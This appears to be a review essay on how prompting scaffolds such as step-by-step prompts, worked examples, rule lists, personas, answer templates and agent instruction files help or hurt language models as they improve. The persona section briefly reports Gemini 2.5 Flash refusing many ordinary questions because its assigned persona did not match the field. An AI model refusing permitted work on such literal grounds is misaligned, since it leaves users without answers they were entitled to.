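Wei and colleagues compared two prompts. Both contained example questions with answers (eight for GSM8K), but one also included the reasoning behind each answer. The comparison isolates the effect of the reasoning, though the examples mean the baseline was not quite a bare model. These are some of the GSM8K results.

| Model | Answers only | With reasoning | Gain |
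|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

The small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and following it led them to wrong answers. A model can benefit from this scaffold only if it can already produce mostly valid steps, which only very large models could do in 2022.

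The scores put limits on the repair rate. With reasoning, the smallest PaLM model solved 4.1% of the problems, so even if all of those successes were new, the scaffold repaired less than 5% of the model's failures. The rate must be between 22% and 34% for the middle model, and between 47% and 70% for the largest. The larger model had slightly fewer failures to repair, but its higher repair rate more than made up for that.

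On easier problems, the gain from written reasoning had already started to shrink. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic questions, the gain was 11.6 points for the smallest PaLM model, 66.4 for the middle one and 52.5 for the largest. The largest model gained less than the middle one because it made fewer mistakes to begin with, solving 42.2% of the questions without reasoning. Written reasoning fixed at least 90% of the largest model's mistakes, compared with at most 80% of the middle model's. On questions that need only one operation, the largest model scored 94.1% with or without written reasoning, and GPT-3 dropped from 90.9% to 88.8% with it.

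Other researchers soon found that a prompt didn't need examples to have this effect. According to the survey *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), adding a phrase such as "think step by step" raised a GPT-3 model's score on MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7%, but helped the more advanced GPT-4 less. The model size needed to benefit has also been falling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this partly to developers fine-tuning models (training them further) on step-by-step reasoning, and notes that a small model can learn to reason from a large model's output. So even before reasoning models appeared, a model's size was a poor guide to whether the prompt would help.

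### Mostly mathematics and logic

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found 110 that compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with the reasoning and 56.1% without it. The researchers don't consider this difference a success for step-by-step reasoning, because it also uses more computing.

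They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found much the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a harder mathematics set, while questions about common sense, language and reading comprehension showed little or no difference. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. On the 13 datasets that tested knowledge, common sense or informal reasoning, only 59 of the 182 pairs of model and dataset showed a statistically significant gain. Of those 59, 26 were on MMLU or its harder successor, where the benefit again came mainly from mathematics.

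This limits what we can conclude when a scaffold doesn't help. If a developer adds a step-by-step prompt to a new model that answers questions about company policy and sees no improvement, the model may no longer need the prompt, or the prompt may never have helped with that kind of question. To test whether a scaffold's benefit has faded, a researcher has to use tasks on which the scaffold once worked.

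The large gains also depend on the baseline. By 2024 many models reasoned step by step by default, so Sprague and colleagues had to ask for direct answers, with wording such as "immediately generate the answer". Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 problems when told to answer at once, 90 when given only the problem, and 90 when told to think step by step. By their method the gain would be 50 points, even though deleting the step-by-step instruction from the prompt would not lower the model's score.

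### When training absorbs the prompt

In that example, reasoning adds 50 points, but prompting the model to reason adds nothing further. Training has *absorbed* the scaffold, meaning that even the "bare" model, with its shorter prompt, now reasons in the way that the longer prompt used to make it reason.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how this can happen. The researchers took a model with no special training in reasoning and used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is trained to make rewarded attempts more likely. The model earned rewards for correct final answers and for following a required layout, both checked automatically, but nobody showed it how to reason. Its answers grew steadily longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition,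 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The prompt in this experiment told the model to reason first and then answer, and it stayed the same during training. With that prompt, the untrained model reached only 15.6%, and training added another 62 points. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) found a similar difference in tests of formal logic. Adding "Let's think step by step" shifted ordinary models partway towards modern logical rules, while models trained to think by reinforcement learning shifted more completely. A step-by-step prompt adds little for such a model because its own reasoning is already better than the reasoning the prompt produced in ordinary models.

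A newer model without a scaffold can outperform an older model with one if training has taught the newer model to do what the scaffold did. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on medical exam questions. Their earlier scaffold, Medprompt, had combined step-by-step reasoning, examples chosen to resemble each question, and a vote over several runs. GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.2% on the MedQA test with Medprompt, while o1-preview scored 96.0% without a scaffold. But training hadn't made all of Medprompt redundant, since voting over several runs still improved o1-preview's results on every benchmark.

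Nori and colleagues also found that prompts could still influence how long o1-preview reasoned. One prompt described an emergency and demanded a quick answer, while another told the model to take as much time as it needed. The second prompt led to more reasoning and tended to produce higher accuracy. This compares the two prompts with each other, so some of the difference may come from the first prompt lowering accuracy.

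A model that has learned in training to reason step by step no longer needs a prompt to do so, which explains why the prompt stops helping. For the prompt to hurt, it must also interfere with something the model already does. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) argues that a step-by-step prompt may conflict with the way a trained model tends to reason, much as written instructions can conflict with an expert's own method. Showing this requires an experiment that changes the model's training and as little else as possible.

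### The same prompt before and after instruction tuning

Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) came close to that experiment in *Think Less, Code Better*, published at a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of coding models. Each size has a *base* version, trained to continue text and code, and an *instruct* version, trained further to follow instructions. The scaffold was a one-line comment above the problem telling the model to think step by step before implementing a solution. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval's 164 programming problems that each model solved on its first attempt, and the gain in percentage points.

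| Parameters | Base, bare | Base, with comment | Gain | Instruct, bare | Instruct, with comment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.8% | 23.2% | +13.4 | 64.6% | 49.4% | −15.2 |
| 7 billion | 17.7% | 34.1% | +16.5 | 84.1% | 83.5% | −0.6 |
| 14 billion | 15.9% | 44.5% | +28.7 | 84.1% | 86.6% | +2.4 |

In the smallest pair, the same comment helped the base model and hurt the instruct model on the same problems, and both effects are very unlikely to be due to chance. The two models have the same size and architecture, so size can't explain why the effects were opposite. On a second set of problems, the effects were smaller but still significant, at +4.0 for the base model and −3.6 for the instruct model. On a third, they were +3.4 and −2.6, though the instruct model's loss could be due to chance.

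If expertise means accuracy on the task, this is a reversal, since the comment helped the model that scored 9.8% and hurt the instruct model, which scored 64.6%. The comment broke at least 23% of the solutions the instruct model would otherwise have got right. A shortage of mistakes to repair can't fully explain the loss, because the model still failed more than a third of the problems. The larger instruct models were even more accurate but showed no significant effect, and the comment broke at most 20% and 16% of the solutions they would otherwise have got right. Further training therefore made the prompt harmful at one model size, but the harm disappeared at larger sizes.

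Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that a limit on output length caused about a third of the loss. The comment lengthened the small instruct model's answers from an average of 227 tokens to 339, and the share that hit the 512-token limit without a complete program rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. All of those answers failed. Among the answers that fit, the success rate still fell from about 67% to 52%, so a higher limit would probably not have removed the harm.

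The base model's gain can't have come from longer reasoning, because its answers became shorter with the comment, falling from 317 tokens to 253. The researchers suggest that base models treat such a comment as ordinary documentation, the kind that precedes finished code in their training data. Their tests of other comments support this. On half of the HumanEval problems, all 11 comments tested raised the base model's score from 4.9%. "Think step by step" raised it to 15.9%, while a comment about using type hints, which are labels for the kinds of data in a program, raised it to 22.0%. For the instruct model, the step-by-step comment was the worst of the 11. The study is good evidence that training can reverse a prompt's effect, but weaker evidence about reasoning, since only the instruct model seems to have treated the comment as a request to reason.

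The instruct and base models differed in prompt format as well as instruction tuning. The instruct models received the problem in a chat format and the base models received it as plain text. People normally use each kind this way, but it means the format is also a possible cause. The pattern did not extend to other model families. The comment had no significant effect on either version of a small DeepSeek model, and the instruct version wrote only two more tokens with it. The comment hurt the base version of CodeLlama, even though the Qwen result suggested it would help.

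### Worked examples in the prompt

Researchers call a prompt that contains examples *few-shot* and one without them *zero-shot*. In 2022, the examples showed a model how to lay out its answer and also got it to reason. They were no longer needed to prompt reasoning once models would do it with only an instruction, or with none. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that for strong models such as the Qwen2.5 series, worked examples did not improve mathematical reasoning beyond what a step-by-step instruction achieved. The examples mainly made the output match the expected format.

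Examples can also make a model perform worse by giving it a poor style to copy. *TEMPER* (2026) tested instruction-tuned open models with eight worked examples in the style of Wei and colleagues. The models averaged 74.9% on GSM8K with the examples and 80.9% with a plain step-by-step instruction, probably because the simple examples constrained how they reasoned. An earlier hint of this came in 2022, when LaMDA's GSM8K score fell from 14.3% to 11.1% after Wei and colleagues rewrote the example solutions more concisely. LaMDA still did better with those examples than without any reasoning, since it would otherwise have guessed, but a newer model already has a fuller method of its own, which the examples may displace.

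DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1 lists sensitivity to prompts as a limitation. It states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and recommends describing the problem directly. Nori and colleagues found that giving o1-preview five examples significantly reduced its performance on MedQA. Across their other medical tests, the effect of examples was inconsistent and slightly negative on average.

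The o1-preview result has two weaknesses as evidence of reversal. At 96.0%, the model had almost no room to improve on MedQA, where some of the questions have wrong or ambiguous answers. The prompt also presented the examples as multiple-choice questions with answers, and examples with full reasoning might have had a different effect. The first problem is worse in *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning under altered versions of real-world rules. A later version of R1 scored 100% there without examples, so examples couldn't raise its score. With them, it scored between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules. But most of the weaker models in that study also did worse with examples, and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89% to 67% on one set of rules, so a lack of room to improve can't be the whole explanation.

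Other tests contradict DeepSeek's general warning. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) examined reasoning models because of that warning, and concluded that examples improve their reasoning and reduce overthinking (needlessly long reasoning). *LogiNumSynth* (2025) gave six models zero to five examples of difficult problems combining logic and arithmetic. More examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, with no consistent trend.

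The results make more sense when we consider what information the examples provide. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested models on algebra problems that differed from both the examples and familiar exercises. Gemini 2.0 and its reasoning version both generally improved with examples, but the benefit levelled off at about ten examples, and accuracy mostly fell beyond 50. The examples probably supplied information about the task that both models lacked.

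Tests on 2026 models fit this explanation. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gave GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus a puzzle about moving around a network whose points were named after fruits. The models had to name the right fruit after seeing 0, 2, 8 or 32 examples. The examples helped stronger models substantially, and GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 of them. The models were told only to complete the pattern, so they probably got much of the information they needed about the task from the examples.

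The researchers had turned reasoning off in two of these models and set it to low in Gemini. The experiment shows that examples can still teach a 2026 model an unfamiliar task, but it doesn't show how examples affect a model that is reasoning freely about a familiar one. DeepSeek's warning is mainly about the second situation. Developers have more reason to keep examples that define an unusual format or an in-house rule than examples that demonstrate long division.

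### Limiting the length of an answer

If training has made models reason at length without being asked, they may sometimes need a prompt to keep them brief. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard tests. On 115 of them (7.7%), small models did better on average than large ones. Hakim then asked three small models and four large ones to answer these 115 problems briefly, for example by limiting a maths solution to 50 words. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%.

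This scaffold seems to help stronger models more, and unlike a step-by-step prompt, it shortens the response. Hakim attributes the benefit to large models elaborating too much on simple problems and introducing mistakes as they go. The large models did follow the instruction, cutting their typical answer from 197 tokens to 78. They scored 61.7% when asked for the answer alone, which suggests that a little reasoning was better than none.

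But Hakim chose the problems because large models had done badly on them, so some of the improvement may be regression to the mean, the false gain that comes from retesting only failures. A large model may fail a problem because of a small detail in the prompt's wording, and any new wording gives it another chance. Repeating the original prompt would not have revealed this, because the models always chose the most probable next token and so should have given the same answer. A better control would be a reworded prompt of similar length that didn't mention brevity.

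Hakim chose problems on which the small models had done well, so if luck were the whole explanation, they should have done worse under the new prompt. They did only slightly worse, so luck probably isn't the whole explanation. The choice of models also exaggerates the effect, because Hakim picked the four large models partly for being especially prone to overthinking. Hakim describes the measured narrowing of the gap between large and small models as an upper bound.

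The brief prompts also changed the answer format. For the multiple-choice tests, the original prompt contained the question and the word "Answer", while the brief prompt instructed the model to reply with a letter and one sentence. The grading program marked an answer wrong if it found no letter. On ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions, the large models trailed the small ones by 71.4 points with the original prompt and by 18.8 with the brief one. The large models had probably often explained the right answer without naming its letter, since models with 32 billion parameters or more are unlikely to have that much trouble with easy science.

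Results on the reading test BoolQ point the same way. Its original prompt already told models to answer only "Yes" or "No", and the brief prompt did not narrow the gap, which went from 23.5 points to 24.3. Hakim attributes this to reading comprehension needing the elaboration that brevity removes. Both explanations fit the results, and a control prompt that fixed the format without limiting the length would distinguish them. Hakim checked 200 randomly chosen responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. But a 1.5% error rate over all 46,035 answers would mean about 690 misread ones, and these would tend to be concentrated in the problems selected because large models scored worst on them.

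On two of the tests, the large models overtook the small ones once they had to answer briefly. These reversals are based on 13 problems from GSM8K and 11 from the science part of MMLU. Hakim didn't try the brief prompts on the other 1,370 problems, where extra reasoning may well have helped the large models, so a developer can't infer from this study that a word limit would raise a model's overall score.

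## Fixed rules and answer templates

A step-by-step prompt leaves a model free to choose its own method, but many prompts are stricter. They specify what information the model may use, which procedure it must follow or which fields it must fill in, often because someone saw an earlier model make a mistake and wrote a rule against it. Such a rule can raise a weaker model's score by preventing a common mistake. A stronger model may not make that mistake, and if it also follows instructions more faithfully, it may apply the rule to cases the rule wasn't written for and get them wrong.

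A scaffold can start to hurt accurate models even at a constant damage rate, but if stronger models follow rules too literally, the rate should rise with capability.

### The Prompting Inversion

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, calls this pattern the Prompting Inversion. Khan tested three OpenAI models on GSM8K problems, using three prompts. The first contained only the problem, and the second added a request to think step by step. The third called the model a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and gave it four rules: use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid "any outside common sense", show all arithmetic, and put the result after the words "Final Answer:".

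| Model | Problems | Problem only | Plain step-by-step prompt | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

One of Khan's examples shows how the rules could help GPT-4o. A host has invited 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. The bags cost $2 each. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and arrived at 9 bags and $18. With the rules, it multiplied 16 by 0.75 and got the right answer of 12 bags and $24.

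On GPT-5 the same rules produced a different kind of error. In one problem, Ben's iPhone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which is one year old, and Brandon's phone is four times older than Ben's. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 took "two times older" to mean twice as old, so Ben's phone was 2 and Brandon's was 8, as the benchmark expects. With the rules, it added twice Suzy's age to Suzy's age and made Ben's phone 3. Applying the same reading to Brandon's phone gives 3 + 12 = 15. Khan records the final answer as 12, but the quoted reasoning never reaches that number. The literal reading is defensible, but people rarely mean it, and the rules had forbidden the common sense needed to recognize that.

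Khan describes two similar failures. GPT-5 did not calculate a lemonade stand's revenue because "the same price" might have meant the same total. It also stopped halfway through a double-discount problem because the question gave no number for the sale price.

### How much the figures support

The rules beat the plain prompt on GPT-4o by four problems. In the most favourable case, where they fixed four answers and spoiled none, an exact paired test gives *p* = 0.125, so a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The actual case may be less favourable, because Khan attributes two of GPT-4o's three errors under the rules to excessive literalness or strictness. If the plain prompt had solved those two problems, the rules fixed six answers and spoiled two, and *p* rises to 0.29. Khan counts three such errors for GPT-5, so the two for GPT-4o also weaken the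 idea that these errors are new in stronger models.

At least one of the examples that favour the rules is doubtful. A problem asks for the next term of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. The terms go up by 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the next is 17, which GPT-4o answered with the plain prompt. Khan marks this wrong and gives 18, based on a rule stated in the problem, but the earlier terms don't fit that rule. Accepting 17 would change the scores to 94% and 96%.

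GPT-5 made 79 errors on the full benchmark with the rules and 48 with the plain prompt. Khan doesn't report how many of these errors were on the same problems, but the difference is significant (*p* below 0.01) whatever the overlap. So there is good evidence that adding the rules to a request for steps hurt GPT-5, but only weak evidence that it helped GPT-4o.

GPT-5 solved 1,238 problems with the rules and the same number without them, so the gain over the bare model fell from 9 points on GPT-4o to zero on GPT-5, with no measurable harm. GPT-5's high accuracy left less room for improvement, but that doesn't fully explain the drop. On GPT-4o, the rules must have fixed at least 9 of the bare model's 12 failures and turned at most 3 of its 88 correct answers into wrong ones. The same rates would have given GPT-5 a gain of about 3 to 4.5 points. The rules therefore either fixed a smaller share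 of GPT-5's mistakes or spoiled a larger share of its correct answers, although rates based on 12 failures are rough.

The grading may also have favoured the rules. Khan's program looked first for the words "Final Answer:", which only the rules required. When an answer had no recognised marker, the program took the last number in the text, so it would read "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40. Khan reports that the program could parse more than 99% of answers, but it could parse an answer and still misread it. If it misread some of the bare models' answers, the rules helped GPT-4o less than the table suggests, and may even have hurt GPT-5 compared with no prompt.

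Khan ran each prompt once per problem, on one benchmark and with one company's models. The paper lists its GPT-5 as a preview dated October 2024, but OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025, so it's unclear which model Khan tested. Because the rule prompt combined a persona, two prohibitions, a request for steps and an answer format, the experiment can't show which of them hurt performance.

### Rules that the model's answer already met

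A better test would use many models and rules that don't make the task harder. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) came close in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, which tested 21 models. For each model, they collected the mathematics problems, programming problems and questions combining several facts that it answered correctly. From each correct answer, they derived five constraints that it already met, on its length, keywords, style, method and structure. They then added these constraints to the prompt and asked the model again.

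On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models, still solved 91.4% of its problems, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, the weakest, solved 64.1%. This is the opposite of what would happen if the damage came from following rules too literally. The trend has exceptions, such as GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 90.9% on a standard test of following instructions but kept only 50.8% of its solutions to the programming problems.

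These damage rates are too high, because the researchers retested only problems the models had already solved. As a control, Qi and colleagues reworded the maths problems to the same length without adding constraints, and six models solved between 92.6% and 97.9% of them. With the constraints, the same models solved between 86.5% and 91.3%, so the constraints lowered each model's score by about 3 to 8 percentage points. The control did not include the strongest models. Their answers may vary less from run to run, which could account for part of the trend. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3.3% of its maths solutions in total, so the constraints can't have harmed its maths performance much.

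The researchers also looked at *attention*, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of the preceding text. The models put more weight on the constraints in failed answers than in successful ones, especially towards the end. The constraints may have distracted the models from the problem, or models that had already gone wrong may have turned back to the constraints. Telling the models to put a correct solution first made little difference.

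Models could follow all of these constraints and still answer correctly, but Khan's ban on common sense sometimes ruled out the right answer. A strong model could perform well under harmless rules and still follow a harmful one. A fair comparison would give models of different strengths the same harmful rule and count how many right answers each one loses.

### Expert personas

A persona is a milder kind of rule, and some models take it literally. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts such as "You are a world-class expert in physics" on six models, with 25 attempts at each question. On 198 difficult science questions, no expert persona reliably improved any model. On 300 questions about engineering, law and chemistry, expert personas helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the engineering persona added 8.9 points.

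The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash did not benefit significantly, although its predecessor had gained from personas. When the prompt made it an expert in a field unrelated to the question, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts, usually because it said it lacked the relevant expertise. This is the kind of over-literal behaviour that Khan describes. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.8 points *higher* on the science questions when the prompt said it was a young child.

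Developers were nonetheless recommending personas in December 2025. According to Basil and colleagues, Google's guide to its Vertex AI service listed assigning a role as a best practice, Anthropic's documentation included the template "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and OpenAI suggested "You are a world-class Python developer" in its materials. This advice is evidence that personas are common practice, but it is little evidence of their effect on accuracy. A role may still help set the tone of an answer, which these tests did not measure.

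### Answer templates

Software that uses a model's answer often needs it in a fixed format such as JSON, which labels each piece of data so that a program can find it. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict formats could make models reason worse but could also help them sort items into categories, perhaps by limiting the answers they could give. Later studies compared how much strict formats hurt models of different strengths.

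*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) compared prompts on 100 hard competition maths problems. One briefly asked for step-by-step reasoning. Another required a long JSON template with fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. A third asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the format from that of detailed instructions.

| Model | Step-by-step prompt | Detailed prose | JSON template |
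|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | – | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The strongest model's score barely fell, while the others' scores fell by 12 to 36 points. On the easier GSM8K problems, the template changed no model's score by more than 4 points. These results suggest that a template hurts when the problems are already near the limit of what a model can solve.

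Much of Haiku's loss came from running out of space, as 49% of its templated answers reached the output limit. With four times the space, it scored 84.0%, less than 5 points below its score without the template. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit and gained almost nothing from extra space, so its loss must have another cause. A more serious problem is that Sonnet scored 93% with the template in the original batch of that experiment, but only 60% and then 63% when Fan later reran it. Fan blames a change in the service that runs the model, because Sonnet's other scores stayed stable. That may be right, but the reruns make the evidence that strong models are immune to harm from the template much less secure.

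Fan also gave the template to the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from the AIME competition. Its score fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a drop that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.092). The template fixed three of its five wrong answers but spoiled 10 of its 128 right ones. Without the template, Opus solved 28.8% of a set of 500 much harder questions. Adding the template fixed 40 answers and spoiled 41. If the AIME loss is real, it is probably largely because Opus had so few mistakes to fix.

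*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models with four formats on maths, science and logic puzzles. When the prompt requested a format, all six open-weight models lost accuracy, by an average of 0.9 to 6.6 points. Among the closed models, the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained 1.2 to 2.5. The loss did not depend only on a model's accuracy without a format, since the weakest open model lost less than one that scored almost 20 points higher.

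Templates seem to hurt performance mainly by displacing reasoning. GPT-4o scored 17% when Fan's template had room only for the answer, compared with 56% when it could reason first. Letting Haiku reason freely before filling in the template recovered about 80% of its loss, and Lee and colleagues found that doing the same with open models recovered most of theirs. Reasoning models already work this way if they can think before starting on the template, which would explain why templates hurt newer models less than older ones.

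### Long lists of rules

Prompts tend to accumulate rules. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check, such as required words and numbers of paragraphs. Once there were 80 rules, no model produced a response that obeyed all of them. A model can follow each rule reliably and still rarely obey all 80. If it follows each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will obey all 80 in about 1.7% of its responses (0.95⁸⁰).

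The share of rules that a model follows is more informative. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) had GPT-4o-mini replace words in meaningless text according to a list of rules, and estimated that it could handle about 37 rules with 95% of the replacements correct. Kutomanov also reviews an earlier test of 20 models, in which the best model followed 68% of the instructions when given 500. In that test, the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain number of instructions and then quickly got worse, while GPT-4o declined from the start.

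So stronger models can handle more rules, but a model can follow a rule and still fail the task. In another experiment that Kutomanov describes, a single requirement on the form of the answer cut one model's GSM8K score from 93% to 27%. A developer who checks only whether the model obeyed the prompt would miss this drop.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Coding agents often receive rules in a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, stored with the software they are working on. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain one. Such a file may mix facts, such as which command runs the tests, with advice on how to work. Only the advice is likely to become redundant as models get better at reasoning.

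Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four combinations of model and agent scaffold (the program that runs the agent and supplies its tools) on 300 tasks from popular repositories and 138 from lesser-known ones whose developers had written files like AGENTS.md. Files generated by the agents lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 on the second, and raised costs by 20% and 23% respectively. Files written by human developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points. None of these changes in success rate was statistically significant.

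The files changed how the agents worked. Agents used a package manager called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more code. Most generated files included an overview of the repository, but the overviews did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. Much of this guidance repeated what an agent could find for itself, and the agent still had to process it. Human-written files improved results for every agent except Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and one exception is not enough to show a trend with model strength.

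Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include in these files only requirements that the repository doesn't already state. But OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code generate the files using built-in prompts that include instructions to write an overview. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Code includes an instruction to write a high-level overview and a warning against listing parts that are easy to discover. Every file that Sonnet 4.5 generated contained an overview.

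*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) repeated the comparison with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Claude succeeded in 53.3% of attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one, while GPT-5.5 went from 58.8% to 56.9%. The study used at most 17 tasks per agent, so it would often have missed even a 30-point effect. Its analysis of failures is more useful, because it found that the agents that nearly succeeded had chosen the wrong design or made a subtle programming error, which no fact in the file would have prevented.

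Claude did change how it worked when a repository's file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, it ran the whole suite 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67 and finished in about 23% less time. Khatri found this pattern in five tasks, and only after looking through the results, so it is a plausible example rather than firm evidence.

### Skill files

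The largest gains come from *skills*, which are folders of written procedures, often with scripts and reference material, that an agent can open when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent scaffold on 87 tasks, with and without skills prepared by experts. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved.

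If skills helped stronger models less, combinations that scored higher without skills should have gained less from them. Across the 18 combinations, there is practically no correlation between the score without skills and the gain (about −0.03). This result depends partly on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model, which gained only 4.1 points. Without it, the correlation is −0.33, which could still easily be due to chance. The table compares models from the same companies, all running in the OpenHands agent scaffold.

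| Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.5% | 47.2% | +13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% | +11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | +8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.9% | 41.4% | +11.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | +15.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | +16.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 29.7% | 53.0% | +23.3 |

The gain shrinks among the Claude models but grows among the others. Even the Claude pattern may be due more to the agent scaffold than to the models, since Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points when it ran in Claude Code instead.

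The benefit depended more clearly on the kind of task. Skills added 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, although the agents' scores without skills were fairly similar in all three. Li and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen less specialised scientific procedure in training. The most helpful skills contained scripts with tested settings, described quirks of particular data sources and gave exact requirements for output files. Long documentation added only 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for short and medium-length skills.

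Three of the combinations also had to write their own skills before starting, and they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. A model can't supply itself with facts it lacks, so this fits the view that the expert skills helped by adding information. But some agents never opened the skills they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task, so missing information is not the only possible cause.

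Agents did worse on average with the expert skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. Records of their work show that some skills imposed a needlessly elaborate procedure or replaced a better approach the agent would have used by default. The largest drop was 7.4 points, a difference of 4 attempts out of 54, which chance could easily explain. The records make it believable that prescribed methods can hurt performance, but they don't show that this is common or that it affects stronger models more.

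The average gain is probably higher than users should expect. The benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and each remaining task came with skills chosen to suit it. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that agents in ordinary use must pick from whatever skills are installed, and proposes experiments comparing hand-picked skills with an agent's own choice from a library.

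## Drafts, self-correction and debate

Some scaffolds give a model earlier answers to the question rather than a method to follow, as a skill file does. These may be the model's own first attempt, a draft by another model, or the replies of several copies of itself. The model then keeps an earlier answer or writes a new one. A new answer can correct a wrong one, replace a right answer with a wrong one, or replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the score unchanged.

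*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three open reasoning models on competition maths, letting a computer program's result replace a model's most common answer. Settings with similar gains differed in how many right answers they replaced with wrong ones.

When a second pass improves an answer, the model may have benefited from reading the first answer, or simply from using the extra call to solve the problem again.

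### One model revising another's draft

In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, Ning, Li and Yu (2026) separated these possibilities. One model wrote a draft, and a second model, the reviewer, then did the task in three ways. It reviewed and improved the real draft, answered the question alone, or received the review request with an empty draft. For multiple-choice questions, the empty draft was two generic sentences and an arbitrary letter. For programming problems, it was a stub of valid Python code that did nothing.

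The improvement over the draft is then the sum of three differences:

- solving afresh: reviewer alone − draft
- structure: reviewer with empty draft − reviewer alone
- content: reviewer with real draft − reviewer with empty draft

The tests were GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), HLE (451 expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam) and LiveCodeBench (1,054 programming problems). In both pairs, a stronger model reviewed a weaker model's drafts. GPT-5-mini reviewed Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's drafts in pair 1, and Gemini 3 Flash reviewed GPT-4o-mini's drafts in pair 2.

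| Test and pair | Draft | Reviewer alone | Empty draft | Real draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pair 1 | 61.6% | 76.3% | 74.7% | 79.3% |
| GPQA, pair 2 | 33.3% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 87.4% |
| HLE, pair 1 | 12.6% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 20.2% |
| HLE, pair 2 | 11.3% | 41.7% | 39.9% | 37.5% |
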